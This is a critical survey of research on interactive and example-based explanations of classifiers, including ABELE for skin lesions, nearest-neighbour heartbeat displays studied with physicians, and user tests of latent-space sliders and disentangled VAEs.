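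One example uses four body measurements from each of 333 penguins. The random forest misclassified a Gentoo penguin as a Chinstrap, and the SHAP values attributed this mostly to bill length and depth. Placed on a line with those values as weights, however, the bird looked like any other Gentoo. It began to look like a Chinstrap only when flipper length was given more weight, and a plot of the raw data confirmed that its flippers were unusually short for a Gentoo. The short flippers are a plausible reason for the error, but changing the weights rearranges the penguins and doesn't rerun the classifier, so it can't show that they caused it. A direct test would be to lengthen the flippers in the bird's record and run the random forest again.

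The chapter illustrates cheem with four datasets and says that the manual work limits cheem to a few cases at a time. The preceding chapter reports a user study in which the slider technique, called the radial tour, made people much more accurate at finding which variables accounted for a pattern. That is good evidence for the technique, though the participants didn't have to explain a classifier.

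### Describing a selected region

A user who sees a cluster on a map usually wants to know what its members have in common. In DimBridge, the user draws a box or a loop around some points and gets a rule made of ranges, such as "male, third class, aged 20 to 45". The rule should cover the selected points, exclude the rest and use few features.

Montambault, Appleby and colleagues, in *DimBridge*, find the ranges by giving each point x a score between 0 and 1:

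score(x) = 1 / (1 + Σ |aⱼ(xⱼ − μⱼ)|ᵇ)

For feature j, μⱼ is the middle of the range and 1/aⱼ is half its width, while b sets how sharply the score falls at the edges. A point in the middle of every range scores 1. A point at the edge of one range and in the middle of the others scores 0.5. The method adjusts all the ranges together so that selected points score high and other points low, with a penalty on large values of aⱼ. If a feature doesn't help separate the selected points from the others, the penalty widens its range until the range covers all the data and the feature drops out of the rule.

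One DimBridge example uses computer-generated animal pictures that another model has scored on 14 attributes, such as "furry" and "size". When the user selects one cluster, DimBridge returns a four-attribute rule that distinguishes cheetahs as furry and spotted. It colours points red if they fit the rule but lie outside the selection, and blue if they are selected but don't fit. Most of the red points in this example were cheetahs that the user's selection box had missed. The colours also help users notice when a rule fits poorly, which is important because DimBridge returns its best rule even when the cluster is an artefact of the projection and no rule fits well. It shows only one rule, though several may fit equally well.

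A rule of this kind describes a group of cases but doesn't attribute the classifier's predictions to features. If all the passengers in a cluster are men predicted to die, the rule will probably include sex whether or not the classifier uses it. DimBridge also needs features that mean something to the user, so it can't work with raw pixels.

The main case study followed one graduate student in materials science through three rounds of work on about 500 theoretical models of an alloy. She used DimBridge to form hypotheses about how manganese affects the alloy's structure, and found drawing a shape along a cluster extremely valuable. Her reaction is encouraging, but she already knew the data well and was studying an alloy rather than a classifier.

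### ABELE: generating neighbours for an image

Sliders and ranges work poorly for pixels, so an explanation of an image classifier often has to consist of images. *Black Box Explanation by Learning Image Exemplars in the Latent Feature Space* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2020) introduced ABELE, a method for producing such explanations. Given an image and its prediction, ABELE shows how the image could vary while keeping that prediction and what could change it.

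ABELE uses an adversarial autoencoder, which replaces a VAE's divergence penalty with a third network, the discriminator. The discriminator learns to distinguish between encoded instances and random draws from the prior, while the encoder learns to make them indistinguishable. For handwritten digits, Guidotti and colleagues reduced 784 pixels to four latent coordinates.

To explain an image, ABELE encodes it and uses a genetic algorithm to generate a neighbourhood around its latent position. The algorithm repeatedly alters and recombines candidate points and keeps those that score best. The neighbourhood must include points with the same prediction as the image and points with other predictions. The discriminator then rates each point, and by default ABELE rejects those rated below 0.5. Because the discriminator checks the latent coordinates rather than the decoded image, a point can pass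 and still decode to a poor image.

The decoder turns the accepted points into images, which the classifier labels. ABELE fits a decision tree that predicts these labels from the latent coordinates. The branch containing the original image gives a rule, a list of conditions that the image meets. ABELE also looks for counter-rules, branches that lead to another class while breaking as few of those conditions as possible. It then draws new latent points that satisfy the rule, checks them with the discriminator and decodes them into exemplars, which are images that should get the same prediction. Points that satisfy a counter-rule become counter-exemplars.

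The tree only approximates the classifier, so an exemplar can be misleading where their predictions differ. Guidotti and colleagues found that ABELE's trees approximated random forests more accurately than LIME's linear models did on all three datasets, while LIME was slightly more accurate for neural networks.

Finally, ABELE makes a saliency map, an image that highlights important areas. For each pixel it subtracts the exemplar's value from the original's and takes the median over all exemplars:

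s[i] = median( x[i] − h[i] ), over all exemplars h

Three invented pixels show what the median can and can't convey.

| Original value | Values in three exemplars | Differences | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 198, 205, 190 | 2, −5, 10 | 2 |
| 30 | 120, 150, 90 | −90, −120, −60 | −90 |
| 100 | 20, 100, 180 | 80, 0, −80 | 0 |

Guidotti and colleagues colour a pixel yellow if its median is near zero. They say that yellow pixels must stay the same to keep the prediction, while red and blue pixels can change. By this reading, the first pixel is essential and the second is free to vary, which is reasonable. But the third also counts as essential, although it varies more than the others. Plain background is yellow too, because it is the same in every image, whether or not the classifier uses it. Unlike SHAP values, the medians don't add up to the prediction, and they measure how closely the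 image resembles the exemplars at each pixel, not how much the pixel affects the classifier.

The exemplars are easier to interpret. For a handwritten nine, they show that the digit remains a nine as long as the top of its loop is closed. A gap there turns it into a four, and a lower part that is too thin turns it into a seven. ABELE can also show intermediate images between the original and a counter-exemplar. Guidotti and colleagues had no human participants, so they tested the images on a simple program that gives a new picture the label of the most similar example. With one to four examples, the program did better with ABELE's images than with real images chosen by two other methods, but the advantage disappeared as the number of examples grew.

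### Explaining a classifier of skin lesions

In *Exemplars and Counterexemplars Explanations for Image Classifiers, Targeting Skin Lesion Labeling*, Metta, Guidotti and colleagues (2023) applied ABELE to a neural network that sorts skin lesions into eight classes. The network correctly classified an average of 83.8% of lesions per class in images held out from training, but only 48.8% in an official test set. Metta and colleagues suggest that the second figure was lower because the test set included lesions outside the eight classes.

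The autoencoder was harder to train than the one for digits. At first it suffered from mode collapse, producing the same few images repeatedly. Among other remedies, the researchers started with images of 7 × 7 pixels and repeatedly doubled the size up to 224 × 224. The final version had 256 latent coordinates. Its reconstruction error was three times as large for the rarest lesions as for the most common, so generated examples of rare lesions are the least reliable.

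For one mole, ABELE produced 100 neighbours. The classifier labelled 41 of them as moles and 18 as basal cell carcinoma, a form of skin cancer, and put the rest in three other classes. The rule had six conditions. One required coordinate 7 to be above −1.01, and breaking only that condition changed the prediction to basal cell carcinoma. Metta and colleagues acknowledge that such rules mean nothing to a doctor, who sees only the images. They think the counts tell a doctor which classes surround the lesion, which is partly right. But the search deliberately looks for neighbours with other predictions, so 41% is not the share of similar lesions that the classifier would call moles.

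The saliency maps did better in this application than their definition might suggest. In *Improving trust and confidence in medical skin lesion diagnosis*, Metta, Beretta and colleagues (2023) deleted pixels from 200 images in order of importance and measured the area under the curve of the classifier's performance. A smaller area means the classifier relied more on the pixels the map ranked highest. The area was 0.461 for ABELE and 0.736 for LIME, so the pixels ABELE highlights tend to matter to this classifier.

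### The survey of 156 people

The same paper reports a survey on whether ABELE's images help people. About a quarter of the 156 participants had studied medicine or dermatology. The survey had ten cases, and the researchers included anyone who completed at least one. In each case, participants first saw an unlabelled lesion with two exemplars and two counter-exemplars, and chose between two diagnoses. They then saw a lesion with the classifier's label and rated their confidence in that label from 0 to 100, once without ABELE's explanation and once with it. The images were fixed, so the survey tested a static explanation.

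Participants chose the right diagnosis 82.02% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Specialists in medicine or dermatology scored 91.26%, and people without that background scored 78.67%. Metta and colleagues take this as evidence that the explanations help people classify lesions. However, nobody attempted the task without the explanations, so we can't tell from the survey how much the explanations helped. Participants could also do well without understanding the classifier, by choosing the pair of examples that looked more like the lesion.

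Average confidence rose from 67.69 to 77.12 when participants saw the explanations. The largest rise, 21.95 points, was in the sixth case, the only one the classifier got wrong. The researchers deliberately included this case, with exemplars that supported the wrong label.

| Classifier's label | Confidence before | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|
| Correct (nine cases) | about 69 | about 77 |
| Wrong (one case) | 53 | 75 |

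Before seeing the explanation, participants trusted the wrong label 16 points less than the correct ones. Afterwards they trusted it only 2 points less, so the explanation had removed almost all of a useful distrust. One case is not much evidence, and non-specialists' confidence also rose by 20 points in one of the correct cases. But one would expect this result, because ABELE selects exemplars to match the classifier's prediction, and they therefore tend to support it whether it is right or wrong.

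Metta and colleagues also expected people to lose confidence after the error. Confidence did not drop significantly across the whole sample, but specialists' average fell from 78.04 in the first five cases to 63.95 in the last four. The last four cases showed different lesions, which may have been harder to judge. Ruling that out would require a second group that saw the same cases without the error.

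Some of these results may also come from very few specialists. The specialists' 20 average confidence ratings, taken before and after the explanation in each case, all end in an even decimal digit, such as 75.6 or 87.0. Averages of whole-number answers from five people always end this way, but a larger group would be very unlikely to produce 20 averages that all do.

*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2024) reports a similar gain in confidence among dermatologists who used a different explanation system. This is further evidence that explanations raise specialists' confidence, but the study did not test ABELE's generated images.

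## Similar heartbeats as an explanation: a study with physicians

Real cases with known labels can contradict the classifier's prediction, whereas ABELE's exemplars match it by design. In *Intuitively Assessing ML Model Reliability through Example-Based Explanations and Editing Model Inputs*, Suresh and colleagues (2021) showed physicians the training heartbeats that a classifier treats as most similar to a new heartbeat, and compared this display with a feature attribution.

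### Neighbours from the last hidden layer

The classifier is a neural network that sorts single heartbeats from an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, into four classes: normal, supraventricular ectopic (an abnormal beat that starts above the heart's lower chambers), ventricular ectopic (one that starts in the lower chambers) and fusion (a blend of a normal and a ventricular beat). It labels 98.3% of test beats correctly, but most beats are normal, and it does much worse on two of the rare classes.

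| Class | Accuracy on test beats | Share of beats |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 99.6% | 89.3% |
| Ventricular ectopic | 95.7% | 7.1% |
| Supraventricular ectopic | 70.5% | 2.7% |
| Fusion | 70.4% | 0.8% |

The latent space is the network's final hidden layer, which has 32 dimensions. The tool finds the 50 of the 81,123 training beats that are closest to the input beat by Euclidean distance. It predicts the most common class among these 50.

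Neighbours in a late layer nearly always share a prediction, so Suresh and colleagues instead show the labels that physicians gave the neighbours. If the labels differ, the classifier is grouping beats that physicians told apart. Agreement is less informative, because if the network wrongly places an abnormal beat among normal ones, all 50 neighbours may be normal and the display will look reassuring.

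The screen shows a histogram of the neighbours' classes and a row of 50 coloured dots, one for each neighbour, starting with the most similar. When the user selects part of the row, the tool overlays those heartbeats. The dots are evenly spaced because Suresh and colleagues thought that distances in the hidden layer would mean nothing to a doctor. The user can therefore spot poor matches only by looking at the overlaid signals, which become tangled when the beats don't match.

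### A beat with 30 supraventricular and 20 normal neighbours

In one of the paper's examples, 30 of the neighbours are supraventricular and 20 are normal. Only three of the 15 most similar neighbours are normal, and these three look much like the supraventricular ones and the new beat. So some of the uncertainty arises because the two classes can look alike. Most of the 15 least similar neighbours have a higher T-wave, the part of the signal that appears as the lower chambers recover. A doctor who sees a low T-wave in the new beat might decide it is supraventricular. Another might find the T-wave ambiguous and order more tests.

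The order of the dots matters here as much as the totals. Of the nearest 15 beats, 80% are supraventricular, but only 18 of the other 35 are. The overall share of 60% depends on showing 50 neighbours, so a doctor shouldn't read it as the probability that the beat is supraventricular.

The classifier's use of the T-wave is also only a hypothesis. The two groups of neighbours may differ in other ways, and the classifier may be responding to one of those. Some differences in label are unrelated to the beat's shape. The physicians who labelled the data could see the beats before and after each one, but the classifier can't, so the training set contains nearly identical beats with different labels.

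An editor lets the user test such hypotheses. Suresh and colleagues chose its four operations with a cardiologist. Amplify and dampen change the height of the signal, and stretch and compress change its width. The user can apply them to the whole beat or to one segment, such as the T-wave. The tool then runs the edited beat through the network and adds a second row of 50 neighbours, with lines linking those that appear in both rows. In one example, the classifier labels a narrow beat supraventricular. Stretching the beat brings in more normal neighbours, as a doctor who associates supraventricular beats with narrowness would expect.

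Editing a beat tests the network more directly than moving a point on a map, because the user changes the signal itself and sees how the network responds. But there is no decoder to keep the edited beat plausible, so a heavily stretched beat may get strange neighbours because no real heart produces such a beat.

### Agreement with correct and wrong predictions

Suresh and colleagues recruited 11 physicians and three final-year medical students through their own networks. Each of the 14 participants used three interfaces. They started with two in random order, the neighbours without the editor and a baseline that showed the predicted class, its probability and the segments of the beat that LIME rated most important. They always used the neighbours with the editor last.

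Each condition had 12 beats, three from each class, and four of the 12 predictions were wrong. At the classifier's usual accuracy on each class, one would expect about two errors. Participants thought aloud, and the researchers recorded how often each participant agreed with the prediction. The table gives the mean agreement rate, with the standard deviation across participants in brackets.

| Prediction | LIME baseline | Neighbours | Neighbours with editor |
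|---|---|---|---|
| Correct (8 beats) | 0.64 (0.20) | 0.70 (0.16) | 0.67 (0.12) |
| Wrong (4 beats) | 0.73 (0.23) | 0.48 (0.27) | 0.50 (0.24) |

Participants accepted wrong predictions slightly more often than correct ones with the baseline. With neighbours, they accepted fewer wrong predictions and about as many correct ones. If everyone judged every beat, participants had 56 chances to accept a wrong prediction in each condition. They did so about 41 times with the baseline, 27 times with neighbours and 28 times with the editor.

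The researchers counted "not sure" as not agreeing, so participants who didn't accept a wrong prediction had not necessarily found the right diagnosis. Often they just wanted more information about the patient, which may be the best response in practice. The neighbours didn't simply make people more hesitant, because agreement with correct predictions did not fall.

The sample is small, and Suresh and colleagues report no significance test. Assuming that a participant's rates in the two conditions are unrelated, the standard deviations give a rough 95% confidence interval of about 0.05 to 0.45 for the drop of 0.25. So the drop is probably not due only to which 14 people took part, but it could be due to which beats they saw. Each condition had only four wrong predictions, so a single beat that everyone accepts instead of rejecting changes the mean by 0.25, as much as the whole effect.

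The choice of beats is a particular concern because the conditions define the prediction differently. In the baseline it is the class to which the network gives the highest probability, and in the other two it is the majority class among the neighbours. *Obtaining Example-Based Explanations from Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that a nearest-neighbour classifier built on a network's own latent space can be as accurate as the network, but the two can still fail on different beats. The wrong class can win by 26 neighbours to 24, which looks doubtful on the screen, while the network can give a wrong class a probability of 95%. Suresh and colleagues don't report how close the wrong votes were.

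The study also had no condition that showed a prediction without an explanation, so part of the gap may come from LIME making wrong predictions more convincing. In *Explainable AI Enhances Glaucoma Referrals* (2024), participants agreed with 92% of wrong predictions when they saw feature importance and with 77% when they saw no explanation. An effect of that size here would account for 15 of the 25 percentage points.

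The study was so small that a difference of 0.02 with the editor is compatible with a moderate benefit or a moderate harm. Participants used the editor after practising with the neighbours, which should have helped them, but they were also near the end of a session that lasted 52 minutes on average. Because the order was fixed, these effects can't be separated from the editor's own.

### What participants said as they worked

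The recordings suggest why people accepted so many wrong predictions with the baseline. Seven of the 14 participants leaned towards the correct class, saw the classifier's wrong answer and then found reasons to agree with it. One began to call a beat abnormal, noticed that the classifier had predicted normal, and decided that the slope of the T-wave looked normal. Participants often couldn't tell what was important about a highlighted segment. One asked whether the model was using its height or its width.

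When they saw the neighbouring beats, ten of the 14 participants explained the prediction by clinical features those beats shared. All 14 said they gave the prediction less weight when the overlaid signals varied a lot. In one case most neighbours were normal, but a participant noticed that these had a P-wave, the small bump produced by the heart's upper chambers, while the new beat and its supraventricular neighbours did not. The participant correctly classified the new beat as supraventricular.

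That participant used knowledge of ECGs to overrule the classifier, and the neighbours made the relevant comparison easy. This is good evidence that the display can help with the task, but weaker evidence that the participant understood the classifier, because the P-wave may not be what separated the neighbours in the hidden layer. Suresh and colleagues did not test whether participants could predict the classifier's output for new beats.

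Six participants used the editor to make small changes and see whether the prediction was stable. Ten of the 11 physicians, but none of the students, used it to test a specific expectation. The students often said they didn't know enough to think of a test. This kind of editor therefore seems to need a user who already has ideas about what should matter.

Participants said that they trusted the classifier more when an edit had the effect they expected. This trust can be misplaced, as one of the paper's examples shows. A physician looking at a beat with mostly ventricular neighbours said that narrowness was part of what "ventricular" means, and predicted that stretching the beat would make it normal. It did, and the physician became more confident in the classifier. But ventricular beats are typically broad, as another participant pointed out, so the physician may have been reassured by a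 sign of a fault in the classifier.

Five participants sometimes couldn't explain what an edit did. This usually happened when they tried to make a beat look more like one of the abnormal classes and the neighbours became more normal instead. Suresh and colleagues attribute this to the small number of abnormal beats in the training data. Participants sensibly responded by relying less on the prediction, but they didn't think of this explanation until the researchers gave it after the session. Participants also tended not to use the editor when the neighbours shared a class, so they were unlikely to use it on a wrong prediction that matched all 50 neighbours.

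### Later comparisons of neighbours and attributions

No later study in this report repeats the experiment on heartbeats. *ProtoSSL* (2026) had seven final-year medical students judge example-based explanations of ECGs, but it compared two models that both explain by example, and it used only cases that both models had classified correctly. Other researchers have compared neighbours with attributions on photographs and X-rays, with many more participants and mixed results.

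Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, asked 320 lay people whether a classifier's label for a photograph was right. Some saw the photograph's three nearest neighbours, which were the training images of the predicted class closest to it in a late hidden layer, and others saw a heatmap of the important pixels. On everyday objects and animals, people with neighbours were right 76.1% of the time, compared with 72.6% and 73.9% for two kinds of heatmap and 72.4% for the classifier's confidence score alone. On dog breeds, people were right 57.2% of the time with neighbours and 61.7% with the confidence score alone. A third of the images in each set were adversarial, meaning the researchers had altered them slightly to make the classifier fail. For an altered dog photograph, the neighbours often showed a breed almost identical to the true one, and lay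 people couldn't see the difference. On unaltered dog photographs, neighbours gave the best results of any method.

This suggests that when people can see how a case differs from its neighbours, the neighbours help them reject a wrong label. Physicians can often see such differences between heartbeats, which fits the result of Suresh and colleagues.

Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, found nearly the opposite. Their 274 participants named the species of a bird, saw an AI's suggestion and could then change their answer. The suggestion was right in seven of 12 cases. It came with no explanation, SHAP values drawn on the image, the two training images nearest to the bird's image in a hidden layer, or both kinds of explanation.

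| Explanation | Switched from a wrong answer to correct advice | Kept a correct answer despite wrong advice | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.1% | 88.8% | 66.9% |
| SHAP | 33.1% | 83.7% | 65.5% |
| Neighbours | 49.0% | 79.3% | 65.4% |
| Both | 50.4% | 72.7% | 63.4% |

People who saw neighbours, alone or with SHAP, followed correct advice more often than people who saw only SHAP. They also abandoned correct answers more often than people who saw no explanation. The difference between neighbours and SHAP in resisting wrong advice was not statistically clear, but it was not in the direction Suresh and colleagues found.

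The displays differ enough to explain much of this. Suresh and colleagues showed 50 neighbours with their labels, so a doctor could see that 20 of them contradicted the prediction. Casolin and colleagues showed two similar pictures without labels. In nearly every case both belonged to the species the AI had suggested, so they would look like confirmation to someone unsure of the bird.

Thinking aloud may matter too, since it makes people spend time on an explanation they might otherwise skip. In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) also had participants think aloud. According to Casolin and colleagues, those participants were more accurate with examples, though they often found feature attributions easier to use. But thinking aloud can't fully account for the benefit, because Nguyen and colleagues found one on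 everyday images without asking anyone to think aloud.

Physicians don't always benefit from examples either. In *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology*, Solomon, Jalilian and colleagues (2024) gave 69 physicians chest X-rays with an AI diagnosis. When the AI was wrong, physicians were right 27% of the time with four example X-rays, 25% with a heatmap and 27% with the AI diagnosis alone. When the AI was right, physicians were right 69%, 65% and 64% of the time, respectively. The tool chose examples that had the AI's predicted diagnosis, whether or not they resembled the patient's X-ray. So when the AI was wrong, physicians saw four clear examples of the wrong disease and none of the right one.

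The choice of examples matters even when they all come from the predicted class. In *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*, Ford and Keane (2025) showed 98 people digits in Kannada, an Indian script they were not expected to know. One group saw the three nearest neighbours of each digit. The other saw three examples that were typical of the predicted class in the regions that mattered most for that class, which made them less similar to the digit. The second group rated wrong predictions at 2.49 on a five-point scale of how correct they seemed, compared with 2.83 for the first group. Both groups rated correct predictions almost equally. The nearest examples of a wrong class look most like the digit, so they can hide the error. The groups did not differ significantly in trust, satisfaction or how helpful they found the explanations. Ford and Keane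 did not test a feature attribution on its own.

These experiments measure decisions. In *Won't you see my neighbor?*, Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues (2022) came closer to measuring understanding by asking 149 people to predict whether a classifier would label an image as baseball. In the last of three rounds, people who saw the image's four nearest neighbours predicted 14.3 of 20 answers correctly, against 12.8 for people who saw only the image. This is a clear gain, but someone who assumed the classifier was always right would have scored 14. The neighbours also made people less accurate when they labelled the images themselves. They were right 93.4% of the time in that round, compared with about 98% in the other group.

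*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviews 51 studies with clinicians and is the recent summary most favourable to example-based explanations. It concludes that these have the most consistently positive results, while attributions often improve clinicians' opinions of a system but rarely their diagnoses. However, only 11 of the studies used examples, and the strongest one tested generated counterfactuals on non-experts. According to the review, direct comparisons of explanation types in one clinical setting are also rare.

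*Never tell me the odds* (Cabitza, Natali and colleagues, 2024), one of the studies in the review, gave clinicians similar cases for each of two possible diagnoses, but no prediction. This is closer to the mixed neighbours in the heartbeat display. Ud Din and colleagues report that accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9% among 16 clinicians, and that specialists benefited most.

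## Learning what latent dimensions mean by changing them

The physicians in the heartbeat study edited signals in ways they could name, such as stretching the T-wave, but latent dimensions don't come with names. A VAE trained on handwritten digits may give each image ten coordinates without any indication that the third one controls slant, or that any of them controls something a person would recognise. Tools with a slider for each dimension assume that people can work out the meanings by moving the sliders and watching the image change.

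Learning what a dimension means should be easier if the latent space is disentangled, meaning that each dimension controls one factor that varies in the data, such as size or rotation. In an entangled space, one dimension may change several factors, or several dimensions may affect the same factor.

### A grid of neighbours coloured by prediction

*Human-in-the-loop model explanation via verbatim boundary identification in generated neighborhoods* (Zeng, Song and colleagues, 2021) presents a tool for examining a classifier's mistakes. The tool encodes a misclassified image with a VAE, varies the encoding one latent dimension at a time, and decodes the results. The classifier labels the decoded images, and the tool colours them by label to show where the prediction changes.

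Next, the user picks two dimensions and a step length, and the tool generates a grid of images, varying one dimension across the columns and the other down the rows. If the image is at 0.4 on the first dimension and −1.2 on the second, a 3 × 3 grid with a step length of 1 covers −0.6, 0.4 and 1.4 on the first and −2.2, −1.2 and −0.2 on the second. Shorter steps show the boundary between two predictions in more detail, and longer steps show more varied images. The VAE for digits has ten dimensions and the one for clothing has 20, which makes 45 and 190 possible pairs, so the user's choice of pair matters a lot. The tool can also find the most similar training image from each of the two classes and show an interpolation between them that passes through the misclassified image.

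In the main example, the classifier mistakes a four for a nine. Zeng and colleagues found three dimensions along which the four turned into a nine, and described them as the sharpness of the circle, its size and the straightness of the line. They concluded from a finer grid that an open circle at the top helps the classifier recognise a four, while rounded lines can mislead it. This is plausible, but most people would say the same about fours and nines without seeing the grid. The line may also thicken as the circle closes, in which case the classifier may be responding to the thickness.

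Zeng and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They use a standard VAE, in which a move typically changes several factors at once. They also point out that the grid starts from the VAE's reconstruction of the image, which loses some detail. If the classifier labels the reconstruction differently from the original, the grid explains a different prediction from the one the user asked about. As evidence, the researchers present case studies they chose themselves, with no participants.

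### The Identikit Game

The β-VAE interface that Metta and colleagues presented in 2025 includes an exercise called the Identikit Game. The player receives a starting image and a target image and has to turn the first into the second. Each row of a grid shows what the current image would become at regular intervals along one latent dimension. The player clicks the preview most like the target, then chooses again from an updated grid. In one example, a player turns an eight into a five in two steps.

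Metta and colleagues trained β-VAEs with between 4 and 64 dimensions, and 64 rows would overwhelm most players. The interface therefore ranks the dimensions and shows only those at the top. For each dimension it decodes one image with the coordinate at −3 and another with it at 3. Under the usual normal prior, 99.7% of values lie between these limits. It then compares the two images a and b with the structural similarity index (SSIM), whose standard formula is

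SSIM = (2μₐμ_b + c₁)(2σₐ_b + c₂) / [(μₐ² + μ_b² + c₁)(σₐ² + σ_b² + c₂)]

Here μ is an image's average brightness, σ² is its variance, σₐ_b is the covariance between the two images, and c₁ and c₂ are small constants that prevent division by zero. Identical images score 1. A low score means that changing the dimension alters the image a lot, so the dimensions with the lowest scores come first. The scores in this table are invented.

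| Dimension | Change between −3 and 3 | SSIM | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Slant, thickness and digit all change | 0.15 | 1 |
| B | The digit leans the other way | 0.40 | 2 |
| C | A gap opens at the top of the loop | 0.90 | 3 |
| D | Nothing visible | 0.99 | 4 |

The ranking correctly puts D last, but it puts A first, although A is the most entangled of the four and the hardest to understand. It puts C near the bottom because a small gap affects few pixels, even though that gap can turn a nine into a four. The ranking can also completely miss a dimension that turns a shape through a full circle between −3 and 3, because the images at the two ends are the same.

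Metta and colleagues write that the β-VAE ensures each dimension captures an independent feature, but a higher β only encourages this. They left studies with human users, including doctors, to future work. They report preliminary observations that players' paths often return to the same regions, but don't say who the players were. They also suggest using players' performance to choose the number of latent dimensions, which is sensible if performance depends on how understandable the dimensions are.

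### Rebuilding a target with sliders

Ross and colleagues had tested a very similar task on people in 2021, under the name interactive reconstruction. A generator g turns latent coordinates into an instance. The task draws two positions, z and z′, and shows the user the instances x = g(z) and x′ = g(z′). The user then moves sliders that change z until

d(x, x′) ≤ ε

where d is a distance between the two instances and ε is a threshold. The target comes from the same generator, so an exact solution always exists. Users who have actively tried for 30 or 45 seconds, depending on the dataset, may skip the target.

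For handwritten digits, d is 1 minus the overlap between the two images. The overlap is the number of pixels that are white in both images divided by the number that are white in at least one. The threshold for d is 0.25, which corresponds to an overlap of 75%. If both digits have 100 white pixels and share 80, the overlap is 80/120, or 67%, which isn't enough. They need to share at least 86, for an overlap of 86/114, or 75.4%.

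Two of the three datasets are synthetic, so the researchers knew the true factors. dSprites contains pictures of simple shapes that vary in shape, size, rotation, horizontal position and vertical position. Sinelines contains curves that add a straight line to a wave:

xₜ = z₁t + z₂ + z₃ sin(z₄t + z₅)

The five factors are the line's slope and height and the wave's amplitude, frequency and phase. The third dataset, MNIST, contains handwritten digits and has no known true factors.

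For dSprites and Sinelines, the researchers compared an ordinary autoencoder, a VAE and a "ground-truth" model whose sliders control the real factors. Each model had five dimensions. They recruited 90 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. Thirty of them did interactive reconstruction, 15 on each dataset, trying to match five targets with each model. The error in the table is the difference between the user's instance and the target, summed over the whole attempt and given in thousands. Errors are comparable only within a dataset.

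| Dataset | Model | Targets completed | Mean time per target | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | Autoencoder | 15% | 81 s | 55.8 |
| dSprites | VAE | 51% | 97 s | 60.1 |
| dSprites | Ground truth | 75% | 49 s | 23.6 |
| Sinelines | Autoencoder | 34% | 99 s | 163.5 |
| Sinelines | VAE | 63% | 53 s | 59.6 |
| Sinelines | Ground truth | 83% | 70 s | 52.0 |

People completed far more targets with the ground-truth model than with the autoencoder. This difference remained significant on both datasets after a strict correction for the study's 435 statistical tests. Time was less informative, perhaps because people could give up on a hard target. Even when the sliders controlled the true factors, people failed to match a quarter of the dSprites targets.

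The MNIST experiment had another 105 participants, 15 for each of seven models. One of these was a β-TCVAE, a VAE with an extra penalty on statistical dependence between the latent dimensions. Another was a semi-supervised β-TCVAE, which also received the digit labels in training and had a separate control for the digit. InfoGAN is a generator that learns to separate the digit from the style of writing without labels. The results for the five models with five continuous dimensions were:

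| Model | Targets completed | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 38% | 15.7 |
| VAE | 40% | 18.6 |
| InfoGAN | 51% | 21.3 |
| β-TCVAE | 62% | 16.0 |
| Semi-supervised β-TCVAE | 73% | 6.3 |

The standard VAE was hardly better than the autoencoder. This is a bad sign for Zeng and colleagues' grid, which uses a standard VAE on the same digits with twice as many dimensions. The Identikit Game's β-VAE is more like the β-TCVAE, so its players may do better.

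The semi-supervised model did best partly because the researchers had built in one of the meanings, the digit, which users could choose with a row of unlabelled buttons. All ten participants in a separate think-aloud study commented on how this helped, and eight also found the other dimensions at least partly understandable.

With ten continuous dimensions, the completion rate was 35% for the autoencoder and 71% for the semi-supervised model. The real gap is probably larger, because the researchers excluded people who completed none of the seven targets. They kept only 42% of participants for the autoencoder, compared with 88% for the semi-supervised model.

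### Whether completing a target shows understanding

People can match a target without understanding the sliders. Participants who couldn't make sense of a model often moved one slider at a time until the overlap percentage shown on the screen stopped rising. One said this took so little thought that they could hold a conversation at the same time.

The think-aloud study gives better evidence of understanding, because participants could write a label next to each slider. For the semi-supervised model with five continuous dimensions, several people independently chose labels such as "rotate" and "thickness". On average, only 20% of participants could label any of the autoencoder's dimensions. Participants also rated, from 1 to 5, how much they agreed that they understood many of the dimensions. The average was 3.6 for the semi-supervised model and 1.4 for the autoencoder, though only five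 people rated each. With ten dimensions, the semi-supervised model's average fell to 2.4.

In the larger experiments, people also improved most consistently from the early targets to the later ones when they used the ground-truth and semi-supervised models, which suggests that they were learning. But some models may be easier only because they produce a smaller range of images. Ross and colleagues argue against this explanation because the semi-supervised model reproduces digits more accurately than the β-TCVAE, and so should have the larger range, yet people did better with the semi-supervised model. However, its digit buttons also make the search easier, since a user can try all ten without understanding anything else. The Sinelines result is more convincing because the ground-truth model reproduces every curve exactly and people still did best with it.

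Ross and colleagues compared interactive reconstruction with a more conventional test, the single-dimension task. Participants saw an instance and guessed whether one hidden coordinate was low, medium or high. To help them, the screen showed either groups of examples with low, medium and high values or strips of images in which only that coordinate changed. Random guessing would be right a third of the time. The results with groups of examples were:

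| Model | Correct on dSprites | Correct on Sinelines |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 61% | 81% |
| VAE | 76% | 67% |
| Ground truth | 75% | 65% |

On Sinelines, participants scored higher with the entangled autoencoder than with the true factors. The autoencoder's low and high examples were sometimes so uniform that participants could match the curve by eye, while some true factors were very hard to judge from still images. For example, a phase near 0 and a phase near 2π produce almost the same curve, although one counts as low and the other as high. Participants' confidence was nearly the same for every model, so asking how sure they were wouldn't have revealed the difference either.

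This suggests that a static strip of images is a poor test of whether people understand a dimension. It doesn't prove that interaction teaches people more, because the questions in the two tasks were also different. To test this, an experiment could let one group move the sliders, show another group only the strips, and then give both groups the same test.

### Computed scores and corrections by users

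Researchers often measure disentanglement by computer instead of testing people. On one such measure, which runs from 0 to 1, the autoencoder scored 0.14 on dSprites, the VAE 0.40 and the ground-truth model 1.00. Completion rates followed the same order. Other measures can be misleading, however. *Beta-VAE Reproducibility* (2021) reports that an older measure gave almost perfect scores to models that, on inspection, had generally learnt only two of the five dimensions well.

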